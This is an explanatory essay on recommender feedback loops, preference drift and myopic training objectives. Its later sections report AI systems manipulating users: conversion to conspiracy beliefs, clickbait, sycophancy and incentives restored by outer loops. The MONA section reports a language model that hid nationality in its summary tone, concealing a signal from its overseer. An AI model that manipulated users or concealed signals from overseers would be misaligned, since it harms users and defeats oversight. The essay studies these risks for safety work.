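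Suppose instead that celebrity stories have a stronger effect, so that a red draw adds two red balls while a blue draw still adds one. The share of red then approaches 100% in every urn, however the run began, because the number of blue balls grows only like the square root of the number of red ones. A smaller advantage eventually leads to the same result, but it can take a very long time. If a red draw adds 1.1 balls on average and the urn starts with ten of each colour, a typical urn needs hundreds of billions of balls before 90% are red. At ten stories a day, it would be about 70% red after fifty years. The limit may therefore be a poor guide to what happens within a lifetime.

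Recommendation models with memory behave similarly. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown describe a person who chooses from a menu of items, with probabilities that depend on how often she has chosen each item before. They prove that no algorithm can always do as well in the long run as the best fixed mix of menus, because the rewards from that mix may come late and depend on an irreversible early commitment. Their own method has a more modest target and requires every item to keep some minimum appeal, whatever the person's history.

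In the urn, a similar minimum prevents permanent lock-in. If the app ignores a reader's history on 10% of days and tosses a coin instead, her share of celebrity stories moves back towards half, but slowly, because each new story changes the share less as her history grows. Readers whose histories are 80% celebrity stories after ten taps would still average about 69% after a thousand.

### How people react in the published models

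If a feed shows everyone the same item forever, its effect depends on how people react to repetition. If people come to like what they see often, they all converge on the item. If those who dislike it react against it, the audience splits into two camps. If people get bored, they go back to something like their old interests. Published models of recommender feedback make different assumptions about these reactions, and their main results depend on those assumptions.

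Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a person's interest $\mu_t$ in an item or a category that the system keeps showing her. In an appendix, they solve the linear case

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b,$$

which is the equation above without the noise (their $k$ is positive for reinforcement). Interest settles at $-b/k$ if $k$ lies between $-2$ and 0, and it grows exponentially if $k$ is positive. If $k$ is below $-2$, she overreacts so strongly that her interest swings back and forth by more each time.

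Jiang and colleagues set aside $k = 0$ because no real person would have a value of exactly zero. But over a limited period, a small value looks much like zero. With $b = 0.01$, a restoring force of 0.001 gives an average shift of 0.95 after 100 videos, plain accumulation gives 1.00, and reinforcement of 0.001 gives 1.05. After 5,000 videos, the restoring force holds the shift to 9.9, plain accumulation reaches 50, and reinforcement goes far beyond the end of the scale. Researchers could learn very little from a 100-video trial about which of these to expect.

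Their theorems cover random changes in interest. They call interest *weakly degenerate* if, given unlimited time, it is certain to exceed any bound, and *strongly degenerate* if it also eventually stays beyond any bound. Weak degeneracy needs little more than some chance of a rise when interest is above a certain threshold and some chance of a fall when it is below. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change exceeds a fixed size and that, far enough from the threshold, the average change is away from it and doesn't shrink to zero.

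Weak degeneracy is such a weak property that even the restoring-force case above has it, because noise that follows a bell curve always leaves some chance of a change in either direction. Yet that woman spends 99.7% of her time within two points of her baseline and would be more than five points away about once in thirty trillion videos. Only strong degeneracy describes the runaway change that people worry about, and it assumes reinforcement from the start.

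In the same paper's simulation, the sign of the reaction varies between items. A click moves the user's interest in an item by $\delta$ and a missed click moves it by $-\delta$, and Jiang and colleagues pick $\delta$ for each item at random between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. If $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers her interest and a missed click raises it. Since she clicks more often when she is interested, this tends to reverse earlier shifts in her interest. The conditions of the theorem on strong degeneracy therefore don't hold for about half the items, although Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item must diverge.

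Jiang and colleagues conclude that whether a user's interest degenerates depends on the user's own dynamics, while the system controls only the speed. Interest degenerates even under random recommendations, though slowly. Their remedy is to show each item a limited number of times, which requires the pool of items to grow at least in proportion to time. This would help less if interest grows in a whole category rather than in single items, because a new crime video could still strengthen an interest in crime videos.

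Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that the earlier model has no real recommender. It assumes that the system shows every item infinitely often, and that a reaction to one item reveals nothing about similar ones. In their own model, the system describes each item by a list of features $x$ and estimates how much the user values each feature, giving a second list $u$. The item's score is $u^\top x$, and the system is more likely to show items with higher scores. It updates $u$ by the same formula after each reaction, so its rule is fixed although its recommendations adapt.

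In this model, the user likes an item a little more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and a little less if its score is negative. When the system corrects its estimate, the scores become more extreme, and her preferences again go slightly beyond them. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, provided the items vary in every feature direction, this process can only be at rest at $u = 0$, where the user is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the length of $u$ grows with every expected update.

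The proof doesn't establish that the growth is fast or that it matters. In the paper's formula, the user's extra reaction to a positive score $z$ is proportional to $(1-\sigma(z))\,z e^{-z^2}$, where $\sigma(z)$ is the predicted probability that she likes the item. The reaction is strongest at a score of about 0.6. By a score of 3, where the predicted probability is 95%, it has fallen below a thousandth of its peak. The user still becomes more extreme at that stage, but imperceptibly. Facebook's own summary of the research (2021) limits the finding to "certain user behaviors".

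Backlash produces a different pattern. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste $p$ and an item $q$ as arrows of length 1. She likes the item if the angle between them is less than 90° and dislikes it if the angle is greater. After she sees the item, her taste becomes

$$p + \eta\,(p^\top q)\,q,$$

scaled back to length 1, where $\eta$ is her sensitivity. Because $p^\top q$ is positive for items she likes and negative for items she dislikes, she moves towards the first and away from the second. If the system keeps showing her the same item, the tangent of her angle to it (or to its exact opposite, if she disliked it) shrinks by a factor of $1 + \eta$ each time.

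Suppose $\eta = 0.05$ and two users start at 80° and 100° from the item, so that the first mildly likes it and the second mildly dislikes it. After 100 showings, the first is about 2.5° from the item and the second is 2.5° from its opposite. The gap between them grows from 20° to 175°, although both saw the same thing. A personalised feed that shows each user her favourite item avoids this split, but users with similar tastes then converge on whichever item is nearest, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

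High ratings are also very easy to get in their model. The system can pick any item the user doesn't dislike and show it forever, and her taste will come to match it. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed bound, however long this goes on. Over a long period, policies that lead the same person to very different tastes therefore earn nearly the same ratings, and a system can bring about one of these outcomes without preferring it.

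Repeatedly showing her the available item closest to her taste still moves her taste to that item. To keep her taste where it was, Dean and Morgenstern instead choose items at random, with weights calculated so that the pushes balance around her starting point. Her taste stays close to that point if the pool has suitable items on all sides and her sensitivity fades over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, her taste never fully settles.

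Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticise Jiang and colleagues' model because nobody develops unlimited interest in one kind of content. They also question whether Kalimeris and colleagues have the causes right, since in that model the system's estimate changes the user's real preferences directly. They start from effects that psychologists have measured in people. For *mere exposure*, the tendency to like what is familiar, a taste $\pi_t$ moves a fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, $v_t$:

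$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t).$$

Curmei and colleagues model *hedonic adaptation*, the fading of pleasure or displeasure over time, by replacing $v_t$ with a fixed personal baseline. A third rule moves people towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. In simulation, this rule made interest rise and collapse in cycles, a pattern the researchers had not found in the psychological literature.

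They prove that under any mixture of these rules (with strengths that add up to at most 1), preferences stay within bounds whatever the system recommends, though they can still change a lot. Mere exposure is also a restoring force, but it pulls preferences towards the content. With a strength of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, both values that appear in their simulations, a person who kept seeing one item would settle 91% of the way from her baseline to that item.

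In the experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, more exposure sometimes raised people's ratings and sometimes lowered them. In one, people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In others, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These exposures were short, and someone who likes a particular song less after a minute could still like the genre more after a year, so the results don't show which equation describes a person who has used a feed for months.

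Users can also ignore what the system offers. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan or false content, while records of real users suggest that most people reach extreme content by other routes. These automated accounts have no user whose tastes could pull them back. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a simple simulation to explain the difference, and conclude that audits should consider how much users value the content.

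Users can also resist deliberately by refusing tempting items, as in Shirali's model. In that model, users don't have to look nearly as far ahead to steer the algorithm if they can signal disinterest with a small extra click. Such resistance would correct the feed when it strayed from what people want, but it wouldn't protect someone whose wants had already changed, because she would no longer see anything to correct.

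Reinforcement can also make groups of users more alike, as it did in the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), where small biases grew with each round of use.

### Whether competing influences cancel

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are fairly stable because people think critically and because these beliefs already withstand competitive pressure. A natural way to fill in the argument is that competing influences cancel, though Farquhar and colleagues don't claim this. For example, a feed pushes the woman towards fear, a newspaper pushes her away from it, and on balance her beliefs stay the same.

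For that to work, the influences have to be sufficiently independent. Suppose she divides her attention equally among $N$ sources, each of which pushes her by $b$ plus noise with standard deviation $s$, and the noise in any two sources has correlation $r$. The average push still has mean $b$, and its variance is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

If $r = 0$ and $s = 0.2$, a hundred sources reduce the standard deviation to 0.02. If $r = 0.2$, perhaps because many of them rely on the same news agencies, a hundred sources reduce it only to 0.091, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.089. Five independent sources would reduce it further than these hundred do.

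The shared bias $b$ is 0.01 whether there is one source or a hundred. If each source has its own bias, these biases cancel only to the extent that they are scattered around zero, and having many sources doesn't guarantee that. Several feeds that all use taps to select items from similar pools may well be biased in the same direction. Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping a taste fixed shows that opposing pushes can be made to balance, but the weights have to suit both the person and the available items. Nobody sets such weights for the mix of influences a person encounters.

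A similar problem arises when many people rely on the same few chatbots. Suppose that every adviser, human or machine, has a bias that typically moves people 0.01 points per conversation, and that these biases average zero across advisers. If ten million people each have a different adviser, the population average typically moves 0.01/√10,000,000, or about 0.000003 points per conversation. If they are split evenly among four chatbots with independent biases, it moves 0.005 points, about 1,600 times as much. If the chatbots' biases have a correlation of 0.5, it moves about 0.008 points. Over 400 conversations, if nothing pulls people back, the average would then typically move about 3 points, compared with about 0.001 when everyone had a different adviser.

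The chatbots in this example are no more biased than the human advisers, and the typical individual moves just as far with either. But the individual shifts, which used to cancel across the population, now largely don't. How much this matters in practice depends on how similar different chatbots' biases are, and on how much else people read and whom else they talk to. Even similar chatbots may not produce a visible common shift, because a shared tendency to agree with the user pushes people with opposite views apart.

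The restoring force provides a better argument for stability. Diluting the feed with other influences only delays the change. If the feed accounts for a tenth of what affects her rating and everything else is neutral, the drift falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per video, and an average shift of one point takes 1,000 videos instead of 100. But if she checks alarming claims against what she knows, or her friends argue with her more as her views become more unusual, the pull back grows with the shift. That could hold the shift at $b/k$ for as long as she uses the feed. Critical thinking fits this argument better than it fits cancellation.

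A pull back toward friends' views doesn't stop the group's drift if the friends use the same feed, because the average each person returns to is itself moving. Suppose each video shifts everyone's view by 0.01 in the same direction, and each person also closes 5% of the gap between her view and the group's average at each step. These corrections add up to zero across the group, so they keep people's views close together without slowing the average. After 100 videos, the average has moved by 1.0, as it would have without the corrections. It can settle only if at least some members respond to something the feed doesn't change, such as the city's crime figures.

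## What a myopic objective removes and what it leaves

The feeds in these calculations gain nothing from the shifts they cause. Much of the work on protecting users is about systems that do gain from such shifts, and the simplest remedy for those systems is a myopic objective.

Suppose the news app could turn a reader into someone who taps half of everything, but only by first showing her thirty mornings of dull stories that she taps 10% of the time. She would tap ordinary stories 30% of the time, so the app loses 6 taps over the thirty mornings. After that, it gains 0.2 taps a morning, and by the end of the year it is 61 taps ahead. An app that adds up the year's taps would score higher with this plan, but one that scores each morning separately would not, because the dull story gets fewer taps than the ordinary one on each of the thirty mornings and the later gain doesn't count toward those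 mornings' scores.

The main attraction of myopia is that designers can rule out a plan without foreseeing it. To penalise manipulation, by contrast, they need a description of it. Krueger and colleagues argue that controlling a learner's incentives discourages whole classes of strategy, such as any that rely on changing people's preferences, even when designers cannot describe the specific strategies.

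### Three effects of a shorter horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Some recommend them, but others have described one-step systems that still have an incentive to influence people, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

A shorter horizon limits the kinds of influence a system can carry out. If teaching someone a difficult idea or talking her out of a belief takes at least $N$ steps, a system whose training episodes are shorter than $N$ steps never finishes, so training cannot reward it for succeeding. A longer horizon allows slower methods as well as all the quick ones.

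Influence also pays off less often. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, and a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first one, which scores −100. Once converted, he likes them, and each later one scores +100. Over $H$ steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

which is −100 for one step, zero for two and positive from the third onwards. Converting Bob is optimal for any horizon longer than two. A myopic system sees only the −100 and leaves him alone.

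How long the horizon must be for influence to be optimal depends on how much reward the system loses at first relative to what it gains later. If the converted Bob valued each theory at 1 instead of 100, and inaction scored zero, converting him would yield more total reward than inaction only over more than 101 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple settings with two possible user states, no randomness and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon, because the system bears the initial loss once and gains the advantage at every later step.

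The third effect is a drawback of myopia, because a short horizon ignores the long-term harm of influence. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than real news but leaves the reader disillusioned and less engaged afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader taps 40% of clickbait and 30% of news, but one clickbait story disillusions her for good, after which she taps 5% of clickbait and 15% of news. An app with a horizon of one morning shows her clickbait first and news from then on. Over two mornings, clickbait followed by news would bring 0.55 taps on average, while news on both mornings would bring 0.60, so an app with a longer horizon starts with news. After a year, the myopic app has about 55 taps, and an app that always showed news has about 110.

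Carroll and colleagues write in a caption that a system with a horizon of one would always choose clickbait. But under the optimal policies in their appendix, the system shows clickbait to a reader who still trusts it and switches to news once the reader no longer does, after the harm has happened. A longer horizon doesn't remove clickbait entirely if the episode has a fixed end, because on the last step there is no later reward to lose. A system that replans at each step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches such an end and keeps showing news.

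Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one harm and introduce another. Carroll and colleagues describe YouTube's attempt to reduce clickbait this way as successful, but warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make people addicted. The incentive to influence people can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction always gives 1. Inaction is better for horizons of two to five steps, influence is better for six to fifteen, and inaction is better again from sixteen. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

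### An objective with no term for the later user

For drift, what matters is how the horizon changes the ranking of items. Suppose item $i$ earns immediate reward $r_i$ and moves the user's state by $e_i$, and let $v$ be the amount by which each extra point of shift would raise all later reward. To a first approximation, a far-sighted system ranks items by

$$r_i + v\,e_i,$$

and a myopic system ranks them by $r_i$ alone. Since the user's later state does not appear in the myopic ranking, the system neither seeks the shift nor resists it.

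In the earlier feed example, a woman taps 12% of alarming videos, each of which raises her fear rating by 0.1, and 8% of reassuring videos, each of which lowers it by 0.1. A myopic feed that always picks the type she is more likely to tap shows her alarming videos. If fear makes her tap more later ($v > 0$), a far-sighted feed also shows alarming videos, so the drift is the same with a shaping incentive as without one. The two feeds differ only if each point of fear reduces her later taps by more than 0.2 ($v < -0.2$). In that case, the far-sighted feed shows reassuring videos, while the myopic one still shows alarming ones.

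Myopia helps her if the tap rates are reversed. With reassuring videos at 12% and alarming ones at 8%, a far-sighted feed would frighten her whenever $v$ exceeded 0.2, and a myopic feed never would. Myopia protects against shifts that lower reward now and raise it later, but not against shifts that come with the item that already scores best. In those cases, the covariance between score and effect produces drift.

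Resetting the system between episodes doesn't change this, because the person still carries the effects of earlier episodes. A chatbot can start every conversation with an empty context, and a feed can delete its logs each night, but the user returns the next day with whatever beliefs she had when she left.

A myopic system also takes whatever state the user arrives in as given. In the conspiracy example, it would never convert Bob itself, but it can keep him converted if someone else, such as a friend, has already done so. Bob goes back to his original views whenever the system does nothing. If he arrives converted, however, the next conspiracy theory scores +100 immediately, so the system shows it and stops him from going back.

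The timing of the score also matters. If Bob rates a conspiracy theory after it has converted him, he gives it +100, so even a system with a horizon of one gains by showing it to him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary RLHF, in which people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. A persuasive or flattering answer can change the rater during that single step and so get a higher rating. A myopic objective removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later scores, but it leaves any incentive to change them before they give the current one.

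The length of an episode matters for the same reason. A chatbot whose objective adds up approval over a whole conversation is myopic about later conversations, but it could still gain by lowering the user's expectations early on so that she is easier to please by the end.

### Path-specific objectives and stability

Myopia discards all later reward, including reward that would train a feed to avoid clickbait. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues are more selective. They let a system plan ahead but remove any reward it would gain through its effects on one protected part of the world, called the *delicate state*. A state is delicate if deliberate action can easily harm it and a reward for it is hard to write down. For instance, it may be unethical to rank people's political views, and the law may forbid deliberately moving the price of an asset.

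Let $Z$ be the delicate state, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The system scores $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the total reward that would follow from $a$ if $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$. An action can still change $Z$, but the change doesn't count towards the score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in $Z_{\bar a}$. Designers can simulate a default policy that they trust, use a rule for how the state usually develops, or freeze the state at its current value. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot in general identify the quantity, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

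Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds it blocked, and takes the long one.

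If that agent sometimes acts at random, it may push the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, because his position is now part of its starting situation. With random actions 10% of the time, its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues often see this as desirable, since the agent adapts to events it did not cause on purpose. It is less reassuring for a user who is drifting, because if the designers freeze $Z$ at its current value for each new decision, every incidental shift becomes part of the starting point for the next one, and the system can benefit from it.

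For the news app, a path-specific objective could count taps over a whole year, including the effects of changes in the reader's trust but excluding the effects of changes in her interests. The app would then avoid clickbait, because losing her trust would reduce taps, and it would gain nothing from changing her interests. But with the original reader's interests held at their default values, the app would still choose celebrity stories every morning, and her interest in politics would still fall by half.

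For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues make safety depend on stability, the condition that unmotivated action is unlikely to do harm. They use an analogy from computer security. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a password does both. Path-specific objectives remove the AI's incentive to act like an attacker, so they suit systems that already withstand accidents.

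One example of ordinary behaviour that leads to harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out harm from every ordinary behaviour the system might display. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". A user's beliefs may stay stable when a feed displays items at random but change when it ranks them by taps, so stability under one policy is little evidence of stability under another.

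### How the incentive can return

A myopic learner can also stop behaving myopically if something outside its episodes selects among learners. Krueger and colleagues built two deliberately simple environments to detect this, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, and a bad guess for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. The other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action:

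| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round, whatever it did last time. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to get more later, for example by making a user more predictable. A learner meant to be myopic passes the test if it defects.

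Simple learning algorithms that ignored future reward passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second process that compares the learners. Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. This didn't change any learner's objective, but if a learner happened to cooperate, its earlier cooperation had usually raised its score by the time the outer loop compared them, so it was more likely to be kept and copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the comparisons were frequent.

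This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and so has a good score now. They found the same problem in a Q-learning agent with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates an average reward for each action. This agent gave no weight to later rewards, but it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

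If the previous action matches the current one in a share $q$ of the learner's data, the average reward is $\tfrac12 - q$ for defecting and $q - 1$ for cooperating, so cooperation looks better once $q$ exceeds 75%. A feed that estimates tap rates from its logs could make a similar mistake. If the readers who see celebrity stories today have mostly seen many before, the recorded tap rate includes any appetite that the earlier stories created. Retraining on those logs would favour celebrity stories for their long-term effect, even though each score in the data covers a single morning.

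Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to counter the outer loop. There are $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, and each learner moves to a different copy after every step. Whatever it invests in one copy benefits the next learner to arrive, so investing no longer improves its relative score. Context swapping brought cooperation down to near the original level in both unit tests, although groups of ten learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each learner eventually returns to the same copy, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear.

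Even perfect swapping would not reduce incidental drift. The learners move between users, but every learner that reaches a given user can still push her in the same direction.

### Companies that select among myopic systems

A company can act as an outer loop without any special algorithm. It tests several versions of a feed, keeps the one with the best retention or revenue, and builds the next versions from that one. Each version may be optimized only for the current tap, even though the company judges it on months of results. Whether a shift in the users is incidental then depends on whether the system being described includes the company, because a side effect of the feed's own objective can still be profitable for the company.

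For example, suppose readers tap 30% of the stories in version A, which doesn't change them. Readers of version B tap 28% at first, but they develop a taste for what it shows, and after eight weeks they tap 36%. The company would choose A after a one-week test but B after a six-month test, even if nobody there knew why B had done better.

The covariance formula also applies to versions of the feed, in place of videos. Suppose a company tests ten versions whose drifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 points per video, and the correlation between a version's retention and its drift is 0.3. The version with the highest retention is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean retention, so selecting it raises the drift by $1.54 \times 0.3 \times 0.005 \approx 0.0023$ on average. If each round produces new versions with the same spread around the previous winner, four rounds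 add about 0.009, which nearly doubles a drift of 0.01. Drift that grows from release to release may therefore be a sign of selection.

It isn't proof of a shaping incentive, though. Retention and drift may be correlated because alarming videos are both more gripping and more frightening, without the fear bringing anyone back. To apply Ward and colleagues' test to the company, we ask whether it would still have chosen version B if its readers' tastes were certain to end up the same under either version. In the example it would not, because B's whole advantage comes from the change in taste. If B had also won the one-week test, the change might have been incidental for the company too.

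An experiment could separate the two cases by swapping the versions at the end of a long trial. If B's readers keep tapping more after they switch to A, at least part of B's advantage comes from changes in the readers. If the advantage immediately shifts to the readers who now get B, it comes from the feed. The company has selected for changed readers only if it based its decision on a test long enough to include the advantage that comes from them. Long tests also let a company find out that clickbait destroys trust, so shortening them would bring back the third horizon effect. This kind of selection also competes with other pressures, including objections from staff to what a version does to people.

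### Myopic training of language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. In its training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the model learns from the reward for each step separately. To preserve useful foresight, an overseer adds an approval score for how helpful each step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the step leads to. The paper uses causal influence diagrams to prove that a model trained this way has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the current step but not those of any later step.

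In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. The model did not learn to do this with MONA, but the hidden signals returned when the approval score was based on how well a frozen copy of the model did when it finished the task. As with the outer loop, information about outcomes restored an incentive that the short horizon was meant to remove.

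These experiments have only two steps and no users, so they support the case against multi-step plans but provide no evidence about drift. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, since agreeing with someone earns reward within a single response. They also warn that the model can still earn reward by misleading the overseer about the current step, and that it might follow longer plans for reasons other than this training, just as models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

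Carroll and colleagues likewise treat sycophancy as influence by a myopic system. A model that optimises only its current answer can still infer what a user wants to hear and adjust the answer to fit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how readily a score for single messages picks up surface features. In that study, chatbots were trained partly to earn Love Reactions. Users had often given these to messages such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate optimisation and 2.8% with aggressive optimisation. The figures don't measure any change in users, but they show that scoring one message at a time consistently tilted the chatbots' behaviour.

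An approval score could in principle restore the missing term. If the overseer expects a response to move the user's beliefs in a bad direction, she can mark it down, and a myopic model will then avoid it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends one of the MONA experiments, suggests that the short horizon suits content recommendation well. It also suggests that the main difficulty is designing approval that captures "genuine user value" instead of engagement. Drift makes this harder, because an overseer has almost no chance of noticing it in one transcript. She would need to measure it across many users and turn those measurements into a penalty on individual responses.

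Myopia therefore removes some kinds of harm and leaves others:

| Kind of harm | Does myopia remove it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changing users at a cost now for more reward later (Bob's conversion) | Yes, unless an outer loop restores the incentive | The later reward never enters the score |
| Influence that takes several coordinated steps | Mostly | Training cannot reward a plan that is longer than the horizon, though the model may acquire one in another way |
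| Lowering a user's expectations early in a long conversation | Only if the objective scores each message separately | The gain falls within the same episode |
| Clickbait and sycophancy | No, and it can make clickbait worse | They pay off at once, and a short horizon hides their later costs |
| Keeping a user in a state that something else caused | No | The system takes her current state as given |
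| Incidental drift | No | The score has no term for her later state, and she carries each shift into the next episode |
| Selection by a company for versions that change users | No | The company counts reward over a longer period than the system does |

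## Simulated recommenders with and without a shaping incentive

Incidental drift still occurs under a myopic objective, but that fact alone doesn't establish how large it is compared with the drift that a shaping incentive adds. To compare the two, researchers would have to test several recommenders on the same person, starting from the same state each time. They can do this only with simulated people, whose preferences they can also read directly instead of inferring them from clicks.

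### Tastes on a circle

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's taste as a direction on a circle. Each item is also a direction, and her engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the exact opposite. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a *slate*, a mix of content, and the user picks one item from it. If her taste is $u$, she picks item $x$ with probability proportional to

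$$P(x \text{ in slate})\; e^{\beta\, x^\top u},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what suits her.

Carroll and colleagues let $\beta$ vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If the slate contains equal amounts of everything, average engagement per step is about 0.45 for a user with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.86 for a user with $\beta = 4$. A user near 270° therefore produces almost twice as much engagement as one near 80°, which gives a far-sighted recommender an incentive to move people.

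Users' preferences also change between steps, under a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. The user expects future slates to look like the most common content in the latest one, and she tends to adopt a taste that would let her enjoy them. However, she gives nine times as much weight to enjoyment by her present taste. All users start near 130° (with a standard deviation of 20°), much closer to the lower peak than to the higher one.

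The researchers trained two policies with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One maximised engagement over the whole interaction, and the other, the myopic policy, maximised engagement only at the current step. Engagement at each step depends on the user's taste before that step's recommendations can change it, so the myopic policy has no shaping incentive.

The long-horizon policy moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them around the higher peak. The myopic policy moved tastes in the same direction, but much less. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the lower peak.

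Carroll and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the myopic policy moving users towards the higher peak. One possible reason is that both policies could choose from only six broad slates. The best-fitting slate would then usually be slightly to one side of a user's taste, and a user who adapted to it would move in that direction.

### Scoring a shift

To judge these changes, the researchers compare them with *safe shifts*, meaning changes that they are willing to trust. They use two. The first is no change at all, so the user keeps her initial taste $u_0$. The second is the path her taste would have taken under a random recommender, which they call her *natural preference shift*. They then ask how well the items she picked would have suited her if her taste had followed the safe path:

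$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The first term is her actual engagement, and the second is how much she would have engaged with the same items under the safe taste. If $D$ is large, the items suit the taste she has developed much better than the one she would otherwise have had.

| Policy | Engagement by current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random recommendations | Sum |
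|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Each figure is a total over ten steps, so the maximum in the first three columns is 10, and an average over 1,000 simulated runs.)

Users of the unpenalised long-horizon policy picked items that, on average, they would have been indifferent to before using it. They would have mildly disliked these items if they had used a random recommender instead. Users of the myopic policy picked items that they would also have liked before using it, but only about a third as much as they did when they picked them.

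Subtracting the columns gives $D$. Measured against initial tastes, it is 3.72 for the myopic policy and 7.57 for the long-horizon one. Measured against tastes under random recommendations, it is 3.70 and 8.58. By these measures, the myopic policy, which has no shaping incentive, produced between 40% and 50% of the gap that the long-horizon policy produced. That is a large side effect, but the ratio is specific to this simulation, which Carroll and colleagues deliberately set up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

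$D$ can also be negative, so it is not a true distance. For the penalised long-horizon policy measured against initial tastes, it is negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93) because the items suited users' old tastes better than their current ones. $D$ does not measure direction either, since an item 40° to one side of a user's initial taste scores the same as one 40° to the other side.

The penalised policies maximised the three kinds of engagement with equal weight, which is equivalent to maximising engagement minus a third of each $D$. The penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, but raised its sum of the three kinds from the lowest of the four policies to the highest. Whether planning ahead harmed or protected users therefore depended on whether the objective accounted for their later state.

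Penalising the myopic policy raised its engagement, even though the new objective gave engagement less weight. This can happen because a myopic policy doesn't maximise the ten-step total, so a change in what it shows now can raise that total by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of penalised myopic systems as "somewhat arbitrary".

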